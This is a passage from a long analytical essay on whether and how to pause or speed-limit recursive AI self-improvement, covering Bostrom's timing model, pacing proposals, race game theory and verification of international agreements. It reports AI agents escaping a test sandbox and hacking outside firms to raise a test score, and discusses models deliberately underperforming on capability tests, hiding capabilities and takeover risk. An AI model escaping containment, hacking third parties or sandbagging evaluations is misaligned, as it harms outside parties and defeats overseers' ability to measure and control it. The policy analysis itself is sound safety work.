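Countries could also agree on a prohibition. With effective checks, this might prevent military programmes from continuing under a national-security exemption. But if development stopped everywhere, no competitor would be left to end the pause, so it could become permanent. The system for enforcing it could also grow into a global tyranny. Without effective checks, the least cooperative states would continue development. Bostrom thinks a more limited agreement might avoid some of these problems. If the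 United States and China were about equally advanced, for example, they could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that their biggest data centres were idle.

### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Several involve bad timing. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another when it would help more. If campaigners call for a pause, are ignored, and no disaster follows, people may take later warnings less seriously.

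Other dangers come from a pause that stops only some of the work:

- Development could move underground, to less careful companies or to less cooperative countries.
- A national-security exemption could push AI into the military, with less public oversight and a greater emphasis on weapons.
- Some parties to an international agreement could cheat, or accusations of cheating could start a conflict.
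- Progress in chips and algorithms could continue, so that AI would advance explosively once the pause ended.

A pause could also fail politically. Governments might add paperwork that slows useful applications without reducing the serious risks. Campaigners might become violent, and AI companies might unite to play down the danger and push safety researchers aside. An economic slump during the pause could make people more hostile to one another.

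Finally, people might never end the pause. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who intends to get into cold water but always decides to wait another minute. The problem doesn't arise in the model, where launching is best once the risk falls below a certain level and delay brings the risk closer to that level. But the people in charge may always be healthy and fairly young, which would give them personal reasons to keep waiting after the average person would prefer to launch.

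Bostrom calls these outcomes plausible but gives no probabilities. He lists far fewer possible benefits of an unsuccessful campaign, mainly more money for safety research and more serious preparation. The harms he lists are a good guide to what a well-designed pause would have to avoid, but they don't show that a pause would be worse than continuing. Showing that would require a similar account of what could go wrong in a race.

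### Objections to the 2026 paper

The paper shocked the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who counts Bostrom among the people who have most influenced his thinking on AI. Häggström thinks it argues for "AI accelerationism" and could encourage company heads who already want to move fast. He accuses Bostrom of preparing a convenient defence, since Bostrom can argue for speed and then, when challenged, say that he was only exploring one ethical view.

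Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and he leaves the interests of future generations for later work. He offers "swift to harbor, slow to berth" only as a possible practical summary. But he thinks the timing question is relevant to policies that people usually debate for other reasons, such as export controls on chips, taxes on data centres and laws that make it harder to lay off workers, because these could also slow AI down.

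Häggström is right that Bostrom doesn't maintain this restraint throughout the paper. In the conclusion, Bostrom calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without repeating that this holds only if existing people's interests are what matters. But *Full speed ahead!* is a poor description of a paper that often recommends a pause at the most dangerous stage.

Häggström also objects that the model leaves out most of what people want. He expects that someone asked what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000 would think the question was mad, rather than answer 20% or even 1%. Many people also want humanity to continue after they die. Bostrom considers people's concern for their families, but argues that it may roughly cancel out, because young people care about their parents and old people care about their grandchildren. This argument doesn't cover concern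 for people who aren't born yet.

Even a modest concern for future generations makes the wait much longer. One reader tested the model by supposing that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of those generations. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, they would wait 19.6 years instead of 9.4, and the risk at launch would be 6% instead of 19%.

Another reader found a disturbing implication in a footnote, where Bostrom says that the probability of doom could also stand for the expected fraction of people who die. Under the simplest model, it would then be worth building a superintelligence that was certain to kill 97% of people if the other 3% would live for slightly more than 1,400 years. Most people would find that monstrous, but if future generations matter at all, a 97% chance of killing everyone is worse, because in the first case the survivors could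 rebuild.

Bostrom answered that he had never meant to show that a 97% risk was acceptable. The simple model shows only that launching would raise life expectancy under its assumptions, and the later models add considerations such as risk aversion. He also saw a moral difference between killing a random group of people and allowing technology to progress, even if both had the same expected effects. He added that a lottery giving everyone an equal chance would still produce extremely unequal results.

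The reader replied that the later models also permit very large risks. For instance, if the initial risk is 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch under the timing formula is after almost nine years, when the chance that everyone will die is still 32%. Bostrom's distinction between killing and allowing progress is reasonable, but it relies on a moral principle that isn't in his models. If people may reject the 97% deal on such grounds, they may also reject a launch that is optimal under the models.

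In replies to other readers, Bostrom said he doesn't think the person-affecting view is correct overall. He thinks it may be one part of a more complicated ethics, and that philosophers can learn from working out what each part implies. He added that governments usually take an even narrower view, since they care little about people in other countries. This is a fair defence of studying the view, but not of using it to decide when to launch.

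The objection about consent is harder to answer within the surgery analogy. A patient normally decides whether to have an operation, but a company that launched superintelligence would be operating on everyone. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority. Bostrom does not discuss consent in the paper. This omission is more serious because he finds that different people should prefer very different launch dates, so no single date can be in everyone's interest.

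### Whether takeoff leaves time for a pause

In 2014 Bostrom thought takeoff might last only minutes, but in 2026 he favours being ready to stop partway through. Developers can pause between reaching AGI and scaling it up only if they notice they have reached AGI while they can still prevent it from going further.

Bostrom expects the period of fastest safety progress to last weeks to months, and the next stage about a year. A two-day takeoff would end before most of this work had begun. If takeoff took one to three years, which fits Lifland's median forecast, researchers could do some of this work even without a pause, and developers would have several chances to stop.

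The two arguments can still be compatible. Bostrom's 2014 estimates describe what would happen if nobody deliberately slowed the process. A takeoff might last two days if an AI had free use of a data centre, but never start if its developers refused to let it work on its own design. To stop a takeoff this fast, however, the developers would have to set limits before they knew they needed them, and the AI would have to be unable to get around those limits.

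A pause looks more practical now than it did in 2014, because large improvements have usually required new training runs and a company can decide not to start the next one. Ord's argument that each round of improvement takes a minimum amount of time also supports the 2026 plan. However, a system that improves mainly through better software around the same model would offer fewer points at which to pause.

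A very gradual takeoff creates a different problem. Bostrom acknowledges that there may be no single launch, only a series of improvements and deployments, but expects his reasoning to still apply. Delay would still be harmful, but the two phases would be harder to identify. If companies release each slightly better model as soon as it is ready, millions of people may already depend on the system by the time anyone agrees that it is AGI. The plan works best if AGI arrives abruptly enough for people to recognise it and then improves slowly enough for them to stop it.

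Hurrying through Phase 1 might also make Phase 2 more dangerous. In 2014 Bostrom worried that faster hardware would produce a faster takeoff and leave people less time to respond. In the 2026 model, a shorter Phase 1 reduces safety research before AGI but doesn't change how quickly the system could later improve or the size of the leading developer's lead. If a race shortened the available pause or encouraged carelessness, "swift to harbor" could be bad advice even for people alive today.

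The earlier example shows how little extra risk would outweigh the benefit of racing. In that example, a 15-month pause reduced an initial risk of 20% to 5.6%. If racing brought AGI forward by a year but raised the initial risk to 30%, the same pause would leave a risk of 8.4%. The chance of catastrophe would be 2.8 percentage points higher, while getting AGI a year earlier would prevent the deaths of at most 2.5% of people. At the actual death rate of about 0.75%, racing would harm existing people more than three times as much as it helped them.

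## The case for deliberately limiting the speed, and the means proposed

Bostrom calculated how long a single decision-maker should wait, but nobody has the power to make every AI company wait. In 2026, AI researchers, chief executives and legislators proposed ways to get that power. Some want governments to prepare the tools for a slowdown in case the world needs one. Others want a speed limit now, or a ban on superintelligence.

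### Preparing to slow down

In its June essay *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic asked for the option to slow down and described what a credible slowdown would require. Several well-funded companies, in more than one country, would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree in advance on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who rules on disputes. Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. It thinks a pause by one company alone would mainly change which company leads.

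Less than two months later, employees of the leading AI companies made a similar request in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which Mowshowitz reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signers warn that AI could advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They want the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions that countries would need to limit the speed of automated AI development, but they don't ask anyone to slow down yet.

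Mowshowitz counted 1,224 signers a day after the letter appeared, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. In an early tally, about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed, but the signers included many of the most senior researchers.

The signers agree less about how they would use the tools. Dean Ball of OpenAI, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, has in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress "still much faster than even today's rate". Micah Carroll, also at OpenAI, thinks the world may soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. The letter is therefore good evidence that many insiders expect a sharp acceleration, but it doesn't show that they want AI to advance more slowly than it does now.

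In Congress, the letter prompted the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, the bill would help the National Institute of Standards and Technology track AI's ability to improve itself. OpenAI had made a similar proposal in a June blueprint, described by the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), to strengthen the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation so that it could measure recursive self-improvement. Neither proposal would slow self-improvement, but a government needs such measurements to enforce most kinds of limit.

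Five state legislators from New York, Illinois and California thought this was too slow. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) called on AI companies to establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. The companies would negotiate it among themselves, and third parties would verify compliance. The legislators still want governments to act, but expect AI to advance faster than governments can respond. Their one-page statement leaves the rate, the measure of progress and the penalties to the companies. It also doesn't mention competition law, which may forbid rivals from agreeing to slow down.

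### Amodei's case for a speed limit

In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave two reasons for slowing down. The first, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was an accident in July. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies to improve their score on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause model training. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could take over the entire internet.

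Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because researchers had nothing useful to do with the time. The models of that period couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people effectively, so studying them for signs of danger was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models fail in ways researchers can learn from. He believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for alignment. An introduction to the Institute for Progress' *Should we pace AI self-improvement?* adds that the time could also go into other precautions, such as better security around biological laboratories.

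Amodei's proposals became stricter over the year. *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared AI to aircraft and proposed compulsory outside testing for four dangers, including automated AI research that could accelerate the other three. The government could then block the deployment of a model that was too dangerous. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI has already had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after American officials examined what it could do. But a company can use a model for research without releasing it, so blocking deployment does little to slow recursive self-improvement.

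Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), closes this gap. According to Parekh's (2026) summary in *AI*, companies at or near the frontier would have to assess the risks whenever a model began training or internal use, and testers could block internal training as well as releases. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, as bank supervisors do. The other two principles are a minimum wait before a much stronger model helps build the next one, and capability thresholds that a company may not cross without matching improvements in safety and security.

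Amodei still rejects a pause. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are very large, and that companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

### Why some people want a ban

Yudkowsky and Soares don't think a speed limit would help much. They argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that nobody knows how to give a superintelligence the aims its makers intend, so the first one built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, however slowly it arrived. They want an international treaty banning its development everywhere. Anyone with more than a few of the most powerful chips would have to accept international monitoring (they suggest a limit of eight top chips from 2024). Research into more efficient AI methods would be illegal. If a country built a data centre that violated the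 treaty, the others would have to be ready to destroy it.

Soares's criticism of the employees' letter shows how far this is from pacing. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, he says that if experts disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it at once. He also objects to the hope expressed in the letter that extra time would let people develop security measures and strengthen oversight, since he thinks neither would contain a self-improving superintelligence.

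Other opponents of racing are less categorical. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, calls for a prohibition on superintelligence that could be lifted under certain conditions. Its statement had over 50,000 signatures when the newsletter *AISN 65* appeared. Christiano, who argued for a slow takeoff in 2018, now thinks that AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

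The choice between a speed limit and a ban depends mainly on how fast safety research reduces the risk. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 60% and a speed limit delays superintelligence by 18 months. If safety work halves the risk each year, it falls to about 21% by the end of the delay. If the reduction is only 10% a year, the risk is still about 51%, and people who expect such slow progress have good reason to want a delay of decades.

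### Limits on computing power

Ord lists several ways to slow recursive self-improvement without stopping it: monitoring, meaningful human control, limits on the increase in capability per month, enforced pauses at certain capability levels, and bans on particular approaches. Governments could also limit computing power or set a minimum wait between generations.

A limit on the chips a company may use for automated research would reduce the number of AI researchers it could run and the number of experiments they could do. A fixed limit would soon lose its effect if AI kept getting better at using the chips. If efficiency kept doubling every three months, as it did in *TasteVal*, a company could learn as much from one chip as it had from sixteen a year earlier. A regulator would have to halve the limit every three months to keep the amount of research constant.

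Regulators would also have trouble telling which chips were being used for research, because a company can use the same chips to serve customers during the day and test new training methods at night. Inspectors would have to see what the company runs on the chips, not just count them. Anthropic dropped a much milder check of its compute during METR's assessment.

A limit on all AI chips would avoid this problem. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would stop the construction of AI data centres until Congress passes a safety law. But the bill would hold back hospitals and ordinary businesses along with AI research, and companies could still move the chips they already have from serving customers to research.

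### A minimum wait between generations

Amodei proposes a "waiting period" to separate everyday uses of AI in research from what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors without human intervention or understanding (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days at first before using a significantly more capable frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait.

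A 90-day wait allows at most four generations a year and a 60-day wait at most six, even if all the other work takes no time. Ord's theorem implies that any minimum wait rules out singular growth, but the wait doesn't limit how much better each generation is than the last. The table shows how much capability could grow in a year under different waits, including the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted.

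| Gain per generation | 14-day wait (26 generations) | 60-day wait (6) | 90-day wait (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 114-fold | 3-fold | 2-fold |
| Twofold | 67 million-fold | 64-fold | 16-fold |
| Tenfold | 10²⁶-fold | 1 million-fold | 10,000-fold |

These are upper limits, and generations now take much longer. gw guessed that OpenAI's latest generation took five or six months, most of it training. At that speed, the wait is mainly a precaution in case generation times fall to weeks or days.

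The wait would delay current research by less than its full length, because the previous model can keep working. Suppose a new model needs 60 days to design its successor, which then takes 90 days to train. Without a wait, one generation takes 150 days. Now suppose the company has to wait 60 days before using the new model, and the previous model works on the design at half the speed in the meantime. It completes work that would take the new model 30 days, which leaves the new model another 30 days of design. The generation then takes 180 days, only 30 more than without the wait.

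If the new model is *s* times as productive as the old one, a wait of *W* days causes a delay of *W*(1 − 1/*s*) days, as long as the old model doesn't finish the research during the wait. For a 60-day wait, the delay is zero if the new model is no more productive at research and 54 days if it is ten times as productive. This is a good feature of the proposal, since it slows companies most when a new model would speed them up most.

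Häggström calls Anthropic's 14-day version hopelessly inadequate. He assumes that six more generations would take AI beyond human control and that nothing happens during the waits, so the total delay would be 6 × 14 = 84 days. On the same assumptions, the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would add up to 12 to 18 months, close to the year or two that Amodei hopes for. But if each model is twice as productive as the last and the older one keeps working during the wait, the delay falls to between six and nine months for Amodei's version and six weeks for Anthropic's.

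The usefulness of a wait also depends on what people do during it. METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks, which would fit into 90 days but not 60. Embedded evaluators might need less time, because they would already know the company and have access to its systems. In 14 days, they could do little more than run tests they had prepared in advance.

A company could get around the wait in several ways. The wait applies only to a model with "significantly greater" capabilities, so a company could train twenty models, each 5% better than the last, and improve by a factor of 2.7 without ever waiting. The agency could prevent this by counting all the improvement since the last wait. The exception for safety work is harder to keep from being misused. Under Anthropic's version, staff may use the new model immediately for safety and security, but a tool that finds out why a model misbehaves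 may also show how to make it more capable.

The wait also wouldn't slow the shortest loops. A model that has completed the 60-day wait could improve its own instructions and tools every few minutes. The minimum applies to the loop from a model to its successor, and doesn't limit how many models a company trains. A company could therefore keep using that model to train new ones while earlier ones wait, and several might become available for research in quick succession.

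### A cap on capability gains

A wait limits only the number of generations, so a second rule is needed to limit the gain from each one. One candidate is Ord's limit on capability increase per month. In practice, this would work like a wait that lengthens with the size of the improvement, so small improvements would be delayed only briefly. If the limit were one point a month on a capability index and a new model scored six points higher than the last, the company would have to hold it back for six months.

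The difficulty is choosing the index. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index has recently raised the productivity of AI research by about 9%. At that rate, a limit of one point a month would let productivity rise 2.8-fold in a year. If each point came to raise productivity by 15%, the same limit would allow a 5.4-fold rise, and the regulator might not notice until later. A participant in the discussion of the employees' letter admitted they had "no idea" how to measure a speed limit.

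Companies would also have an incentive to score badly. They could test a model without its best tools, or train it to do well at research while neglecting the subjects on the test. A capable model that understood the rule might underperform deliberately. The regulator could instead test research ability directly, but such tests take longer and people have to judge the results.

### Stops at set capability levels

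Another way to limit the gain is to stop when AI reaches a dangerous level and continue only when the safeguards are adequate. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated Pausing*, describe how companies could do this together. Whenever a model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses some research and tells the other developers, who pause related work. Everyone resumes only after meeting agreed safety standards. Amodei's capability thresholds would make a similar idea legally binding.

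The leading companies already have thresholds for AI research in their own safety policies, though these differ a great deal:

- **OpenAI.** Its Preparedness Framework of April 2025 describes a "High" level, at which a model helps every researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would. At the "Critical" level, AI research is fully automated. One sign of this is a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.
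- **Google DeepMind.** Its Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 has one level for AI that has substantially accelerated AI progress, and another for AI that can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost.
- **Anthropic.** Its Responsible Scaling Policy treats acceleration as dramatic when AI makes two years of progress, at the average rate from 2018 to 2024, in a single year.

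OpenAI's policy calls for halting development at the Critical level until the company has worked out suitable safeguards. But a company that waits for several months of evidence may stop too late. At five times the 2024 pace, three months spent gathering evidence would bring as much progress as fifteen months at the 2024 pace. The policy partly addresses this by also counting a superhuman AI research scientist as a sign of the Critical level, since a company could in principle detect that earlier.

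Anthropic's twofold threshold is much lower, and METR thought the company's July models might already have passed the early warning level. Older versions of Anthropic's policy committed it to pause training if its safeguards fell short of what a model required. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally, arguing that the world could become less safe if careful developers stopped while others continued. That may be true, but crossing the threshold now triggers analysis and disclosure, and the company decides whether to stop.

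A company can also rewrite its voluntary thresholds when they become a burden. A legal threshold would be harder to change, which is an advantage if legislators chose it well but a drawback if new research showed it was wrong. Neither kind works if tests miss a capability or a model hides it.

### Human approval and bans on methods

The law could slow decisions inside the loop by requiring a named person to approve each new training run, each increase in an agent's access to chips and each change to the systems that monitor the agent. Luuk's simulations suggest that this would slow the most capable agents most. If each generation needed 40 such approvals, one after another, and each took two days, they would add 80 days per generation, about as long as Amodei's wait.

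The same 40 decisions would take a week if the approvers spent an hour on each. Competition would push the approvers to move that quickly, and AI would be writing both the proposals and the arguments for approving them. Anthropic's employees already struggle to review code as fast as Claude produces it. Approval would therefore need a minimum time for each decision, or approvers who don't work for the company and can refuse without losing their jobs.

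Governments could also ban particular methods. They might forbid an AI from changing its own weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) unless a person starts the process, or from designing and training a successor with no human involvement. Amodei thinks it would be dangerous for any company to let AI build its successors this way. Such bans could stop the fastest loops of self-improvement, which a required wait between models would not prevent, without restricting slower research.

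Legislators who ban a specific method have to describe it before they know which methods will matter. A company forbidden to let AI design a whole successor might have an employee choose one of three designs the AI prepared, and call that human involvement. Broader bans are harder to evade but forbid more useful work. Yudkowsky and Soares's ban on research into more efficient AI would cover nearly everything, including techniques that let a hospital run a model more cheaply.

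### Regulatory capture and hype

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies shape the rules to protect themselves from competition. Some of the plan does suit them, because a newcomer would face the cost of audits and embedded evaluators just as it became a serious rival. Amodei also wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", an aim one would expect of a cartel.

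Other parts of the proposal don't fit well with the charge of regulatory capture. The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and a Lawfare article notes that Amodei has repeatedly asked for fewer hurdles for smaller firms. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that states should usually be free to pass stricter laws, and that obeying the rules shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. A company trying to capture its regulator would normally ask for the opposite on both points. OpenAI's June blueprint is more open to suspicion, because it would override state laws after copying parts of them into federal law.

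Other critics suspect the warnings are hype. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic's June warning came as the company, worth almost $1 trillion, prepared to sell shares to the public. A claim that its products may soon improve themselves also implies that they are valuable. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. He concludes that the industry shouldn't regulate itself, which is an argument for putting someone else in charge of the limit. Hype also doesn't explain why hundreds of employees at rival companies signed the letter, or why METR found a real acceleration.

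The most damaging charge is that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, made this charge in a November statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Over 1,000 people signed within a week, from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. Amodei's defence is that a leading company can pull others towards better safety practices, though he concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's example draws others into racing towards superintelligence as well as towards safety, and that Amodei himself admits a company can still influence safety practices from second place.

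Anthropic has taken some steps that cost it money. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the company has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and may extend the delay. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it is also moving over 100 people to safety work. But Anthropic calls these measures experiments and can end them at any time. Amodei describes six weeks as "very substantial", which may be true for a company whose rivals are a few months behind, but six weeks is between 6% and 12% of the extra year or two that he thinks would greatly reduce the risk.

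## Whether rivals could keep to a limit, and what happens when it ends

Congress could make American companies wait between generations of AI and fine any that refused, but no authority can do that to the United States and China. A limit between countries therefore lasts only while each prefers keeping it to breaking it. Their preference depends on how dangerous they think self-improvement is, and on how much progress one could make by cheating before the other noticed and responded.

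### Conitzer's game

Axios describes the position of the AI companies as a classic prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be safer slowing down together but nobody can afford to slow down alone. Conitzer checks this with a simple game. Two players, which could be companies or countries, each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting is worth 1 to the player that does it and nothing to the other. Each start also causes an expected harm of *r* to both players. If the risks add up, a player's payoffs are:

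| | Rival holds back | Rival starts |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 0 | −*r* |
| **Start** | 1 − *r* | 1 − 2*r* |

Starting changes a player's payoff by 1 − *r* whatever the rival does, so both players start if *r* is below 1. If *r* is 1/4, each ends up with 1/2, which is more than the 0 each would get if both held back, so neither wants a limit. If *r* is 3/4, each ends up with −1/2, so both would be better off if neither started. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, and it occurs whenever *r* is between 1/2 and 1. If *r* is 3/2, starting lowers a player's own payoff, so neither starts.

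The game changes if the two players' risks don't add together, for instance because self-improving AI would either destroy humanity whoever built it or never do so. If both players start, each then gets 1 − *r* instead of 1 − 2*r*. With *r* = 3/2 again, a player whose rival holds back does better to hold back too, getting 0 instead of −1/2. But a player whose rival has started gets −1/2 by starting too and −3/2 by holding back. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt. Each player does best by matching the other, so whether they both hold back depends on whether each trusts the other to do so.

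Conitzer compares AI rivals to two neighbours who share a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light candles if they lived there alone. But if one neighbour lights them, the other can't save the house by sitting in the dark. Conitzer thinks people could end up in this position by getting used to small candles before moving on to large ones, much as AI companies got used to racing when their systems were less dangerous.

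In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player gains by starting even when it is certain that its rival will hold back, so trust isn't enough. At *r* = 3/4 the gain is 1/4, so if inspectors catch half of all violations, the penalty must be greater than 1/2. In the Stag Hunt, a player should hold back if it thinks the probability that its rival will hold back is above 1/*r*. This threshold is 2/3 when *r* is 3/2 but 1/10 when *r* is 10, so players who agree that the danger is very high need little trust.

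Conitzer expects the truth to lie between these two versions. If a second start adds half as much risk as the first, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when *r* is between 2/3 and 1, and a Stag Hunt when it is between 1 and 2. Evidence that moved both governments' estimates of *r* from 0.9 to 1.1 would remove each one's reason to cheat while the other complied. But if one government still thought *r* was 1/4, it would start regardless of what the other did.

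### When knowing more makes a race riskier

Conitzer's players decide only whether to start. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model teams that are already racing and must decide how careful to be. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works safely rather than causing a disaster. "Enmity" measures how much a team minds losing, from 0 if it doesn't care who wins to 1 if a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

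The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas.

| Race | No team knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1, maximum capability 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 1, maximum capability 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, maximum capability 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1, maximum capability 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

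In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know nothing about their own or their rivals' capability. A team that doesn't know its position has a fair chance of winning without taking risks with safety. If it learns that it is weak, it can win only by taking risks, and if it learns that a rival is close behind, it has to take risks to stay ahead. When enmity is low, as in the third row, knowing everyone's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own. A leader that knows the size of its lead needs to sacrifice only enough safety to deter rivals from trying to overtake it, and a rival that minds losing less is easier to deter.

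This complicates the case for more openness about AI progress, since public measurements showing that two companies are almost equally advanced could encourage both to hurry. But the teams in the model can't make agreements, and Armstrong and colleagues accept that secrecy may prevent the trust an agreement requires. Inspectors could avoid part of the problem by reporting whether each side had obeyed the limit without revealing how capable its models were.

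### What a month of cheating is worth

Suppose two countries agree to stop when one is three months ahead, and inspectors need two months to discover a violation. If the follower secretly continues at today's pace, it is still a month behind when inspectors catch it. If self-improvement makes its progress ten times as fast, it catches up in about nine days, and by the time inspectors discover the violation it has made twenty months of ordinary progress and is seventeen months ahead. Inspections that were fast enough at the normal pace are then too slow to stop the follower from taking the lead.

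A secret programme might be slower than this because it would have fewer chips and nobody to copy. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that is six months behind and initially gets 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has fewer new ideas to copy as it gets closer, so catching up takes twelve months instead of six. But Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so a follower that starts cheating after one year needs only 8.6 months, and one that starts after two years needs 5.7. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would need 4.4 months if it started cheating when the pause began.

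Inspectors can deter cheating without catching every cheat. In Gan's example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 from mutual restraint, 3.2 from cheating successfully and 1.0 from the open race that follows if the other side finds out in time. Cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time reaches about 32%. As the catch-up time shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to maintain that chance, which costs more. About 19 months into a planned three-year pause, the inspections start to cost more than the countries gain from the agreement. Halving the cost of inspections would delay that point to almost 32 months.

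The dates depend on values that Gan chose for illustration. A country that cheated despite a 32% chance of being caught would still go undetected about two times in three. The example also assumes that a temporary lead is valuable in itself, but in Gan's simulation, a follower that overtakes a paused leader still loses the race to the most advanced AI once the leader restarts.

Deterrence also requires each side to believe that the other would respond. When Gan sets the risk of catastrophe in an open race at 80%, a leader that discovers cheating does better to stay paused than to restart, so threatening to restart would not deter cheating. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made a race less deadly. A higher risk therefore makes the agreement harder to enforce in Gan's analysis, although it made restraint easier to agree on in Conitzer's game.

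### What inspectors could see

AI chips are the easiest thing to monitor, because only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for hidden data centres. Inspectors could count the chips in each data centre and install cameras to make sure nobody removed them. They could also compare the total with manufacturers' sales records, and use satellite images and electricity consumption to look for large undeclared sites. Inspection on this scale has a precedent. According to the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), the International Atomic Energy Agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities.

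Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. Scher and Thiergart favour limiting how much data flows in and out of a group of, say, 128 chips. The group could still answer users' questions, which takes little data, but couldn't exchange the much larger updates needed to train one model across many groups. Inspectors could check the limit without seeing any code. Most of the other technical methods need years of development, though *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford, concludes that countries could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

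Small experiments are almost impossible to detect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the new methods behind the large models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of those methods with less computing capacity than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no reliable way to find every cluster of that size, and an idea in a researcher's head is even harder to detect.

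However, many ideas that work in small tests fail in large models, so a cheat would eventually need larger experiments. Scher suggests reviewing the code of training runs on monitored chips for undeclared methods. This could stop a secret project from using the big data centres to exploit its discoveries. It wouldn't help if the project had a large data centre of its own, which Scher considers the hardest problem.

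Automated research makes secret projects harder to detect. Today such a project needs rare experts, any of whom might reveal it. Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would be the best way to find it. Once AI can do the research, the project needs only chips and a copy of the model, so far fewer people could reveal it.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes a low-tech way to monitor publicly known AI companies. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies, where they could read messages, code and computing logs. They would start with the jobs that used the most computing power and check whether AI agents were doing forbidden research. These inspections could show whether a company was respecting Amodei's waiting period, which a count of chips could not.

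The obvious objection is that this would give a rival country the companies' secrets. AI Frontiers replies that spies can steal most of these secrets already, and that American and Russian inspectors used to count warheads at each other's bases. But a rival might well learn how to build better AI from training code, while a warhead count doesn't reveal how to improve the weapon. Anthropic withheld much of METR's evidence from the public because it could help competitors, so the companies would probably resist.

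Chip tracking will also become less effective as training AI takes fewer chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) defines an "enforcement breaking point" as the amount of computing power at which a policy stops working. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates that better algorithms make training about 3.5 times as efficient every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 230 in three years, so inspectors would have to watch many more chip owners.

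### The rivalry in late 2026

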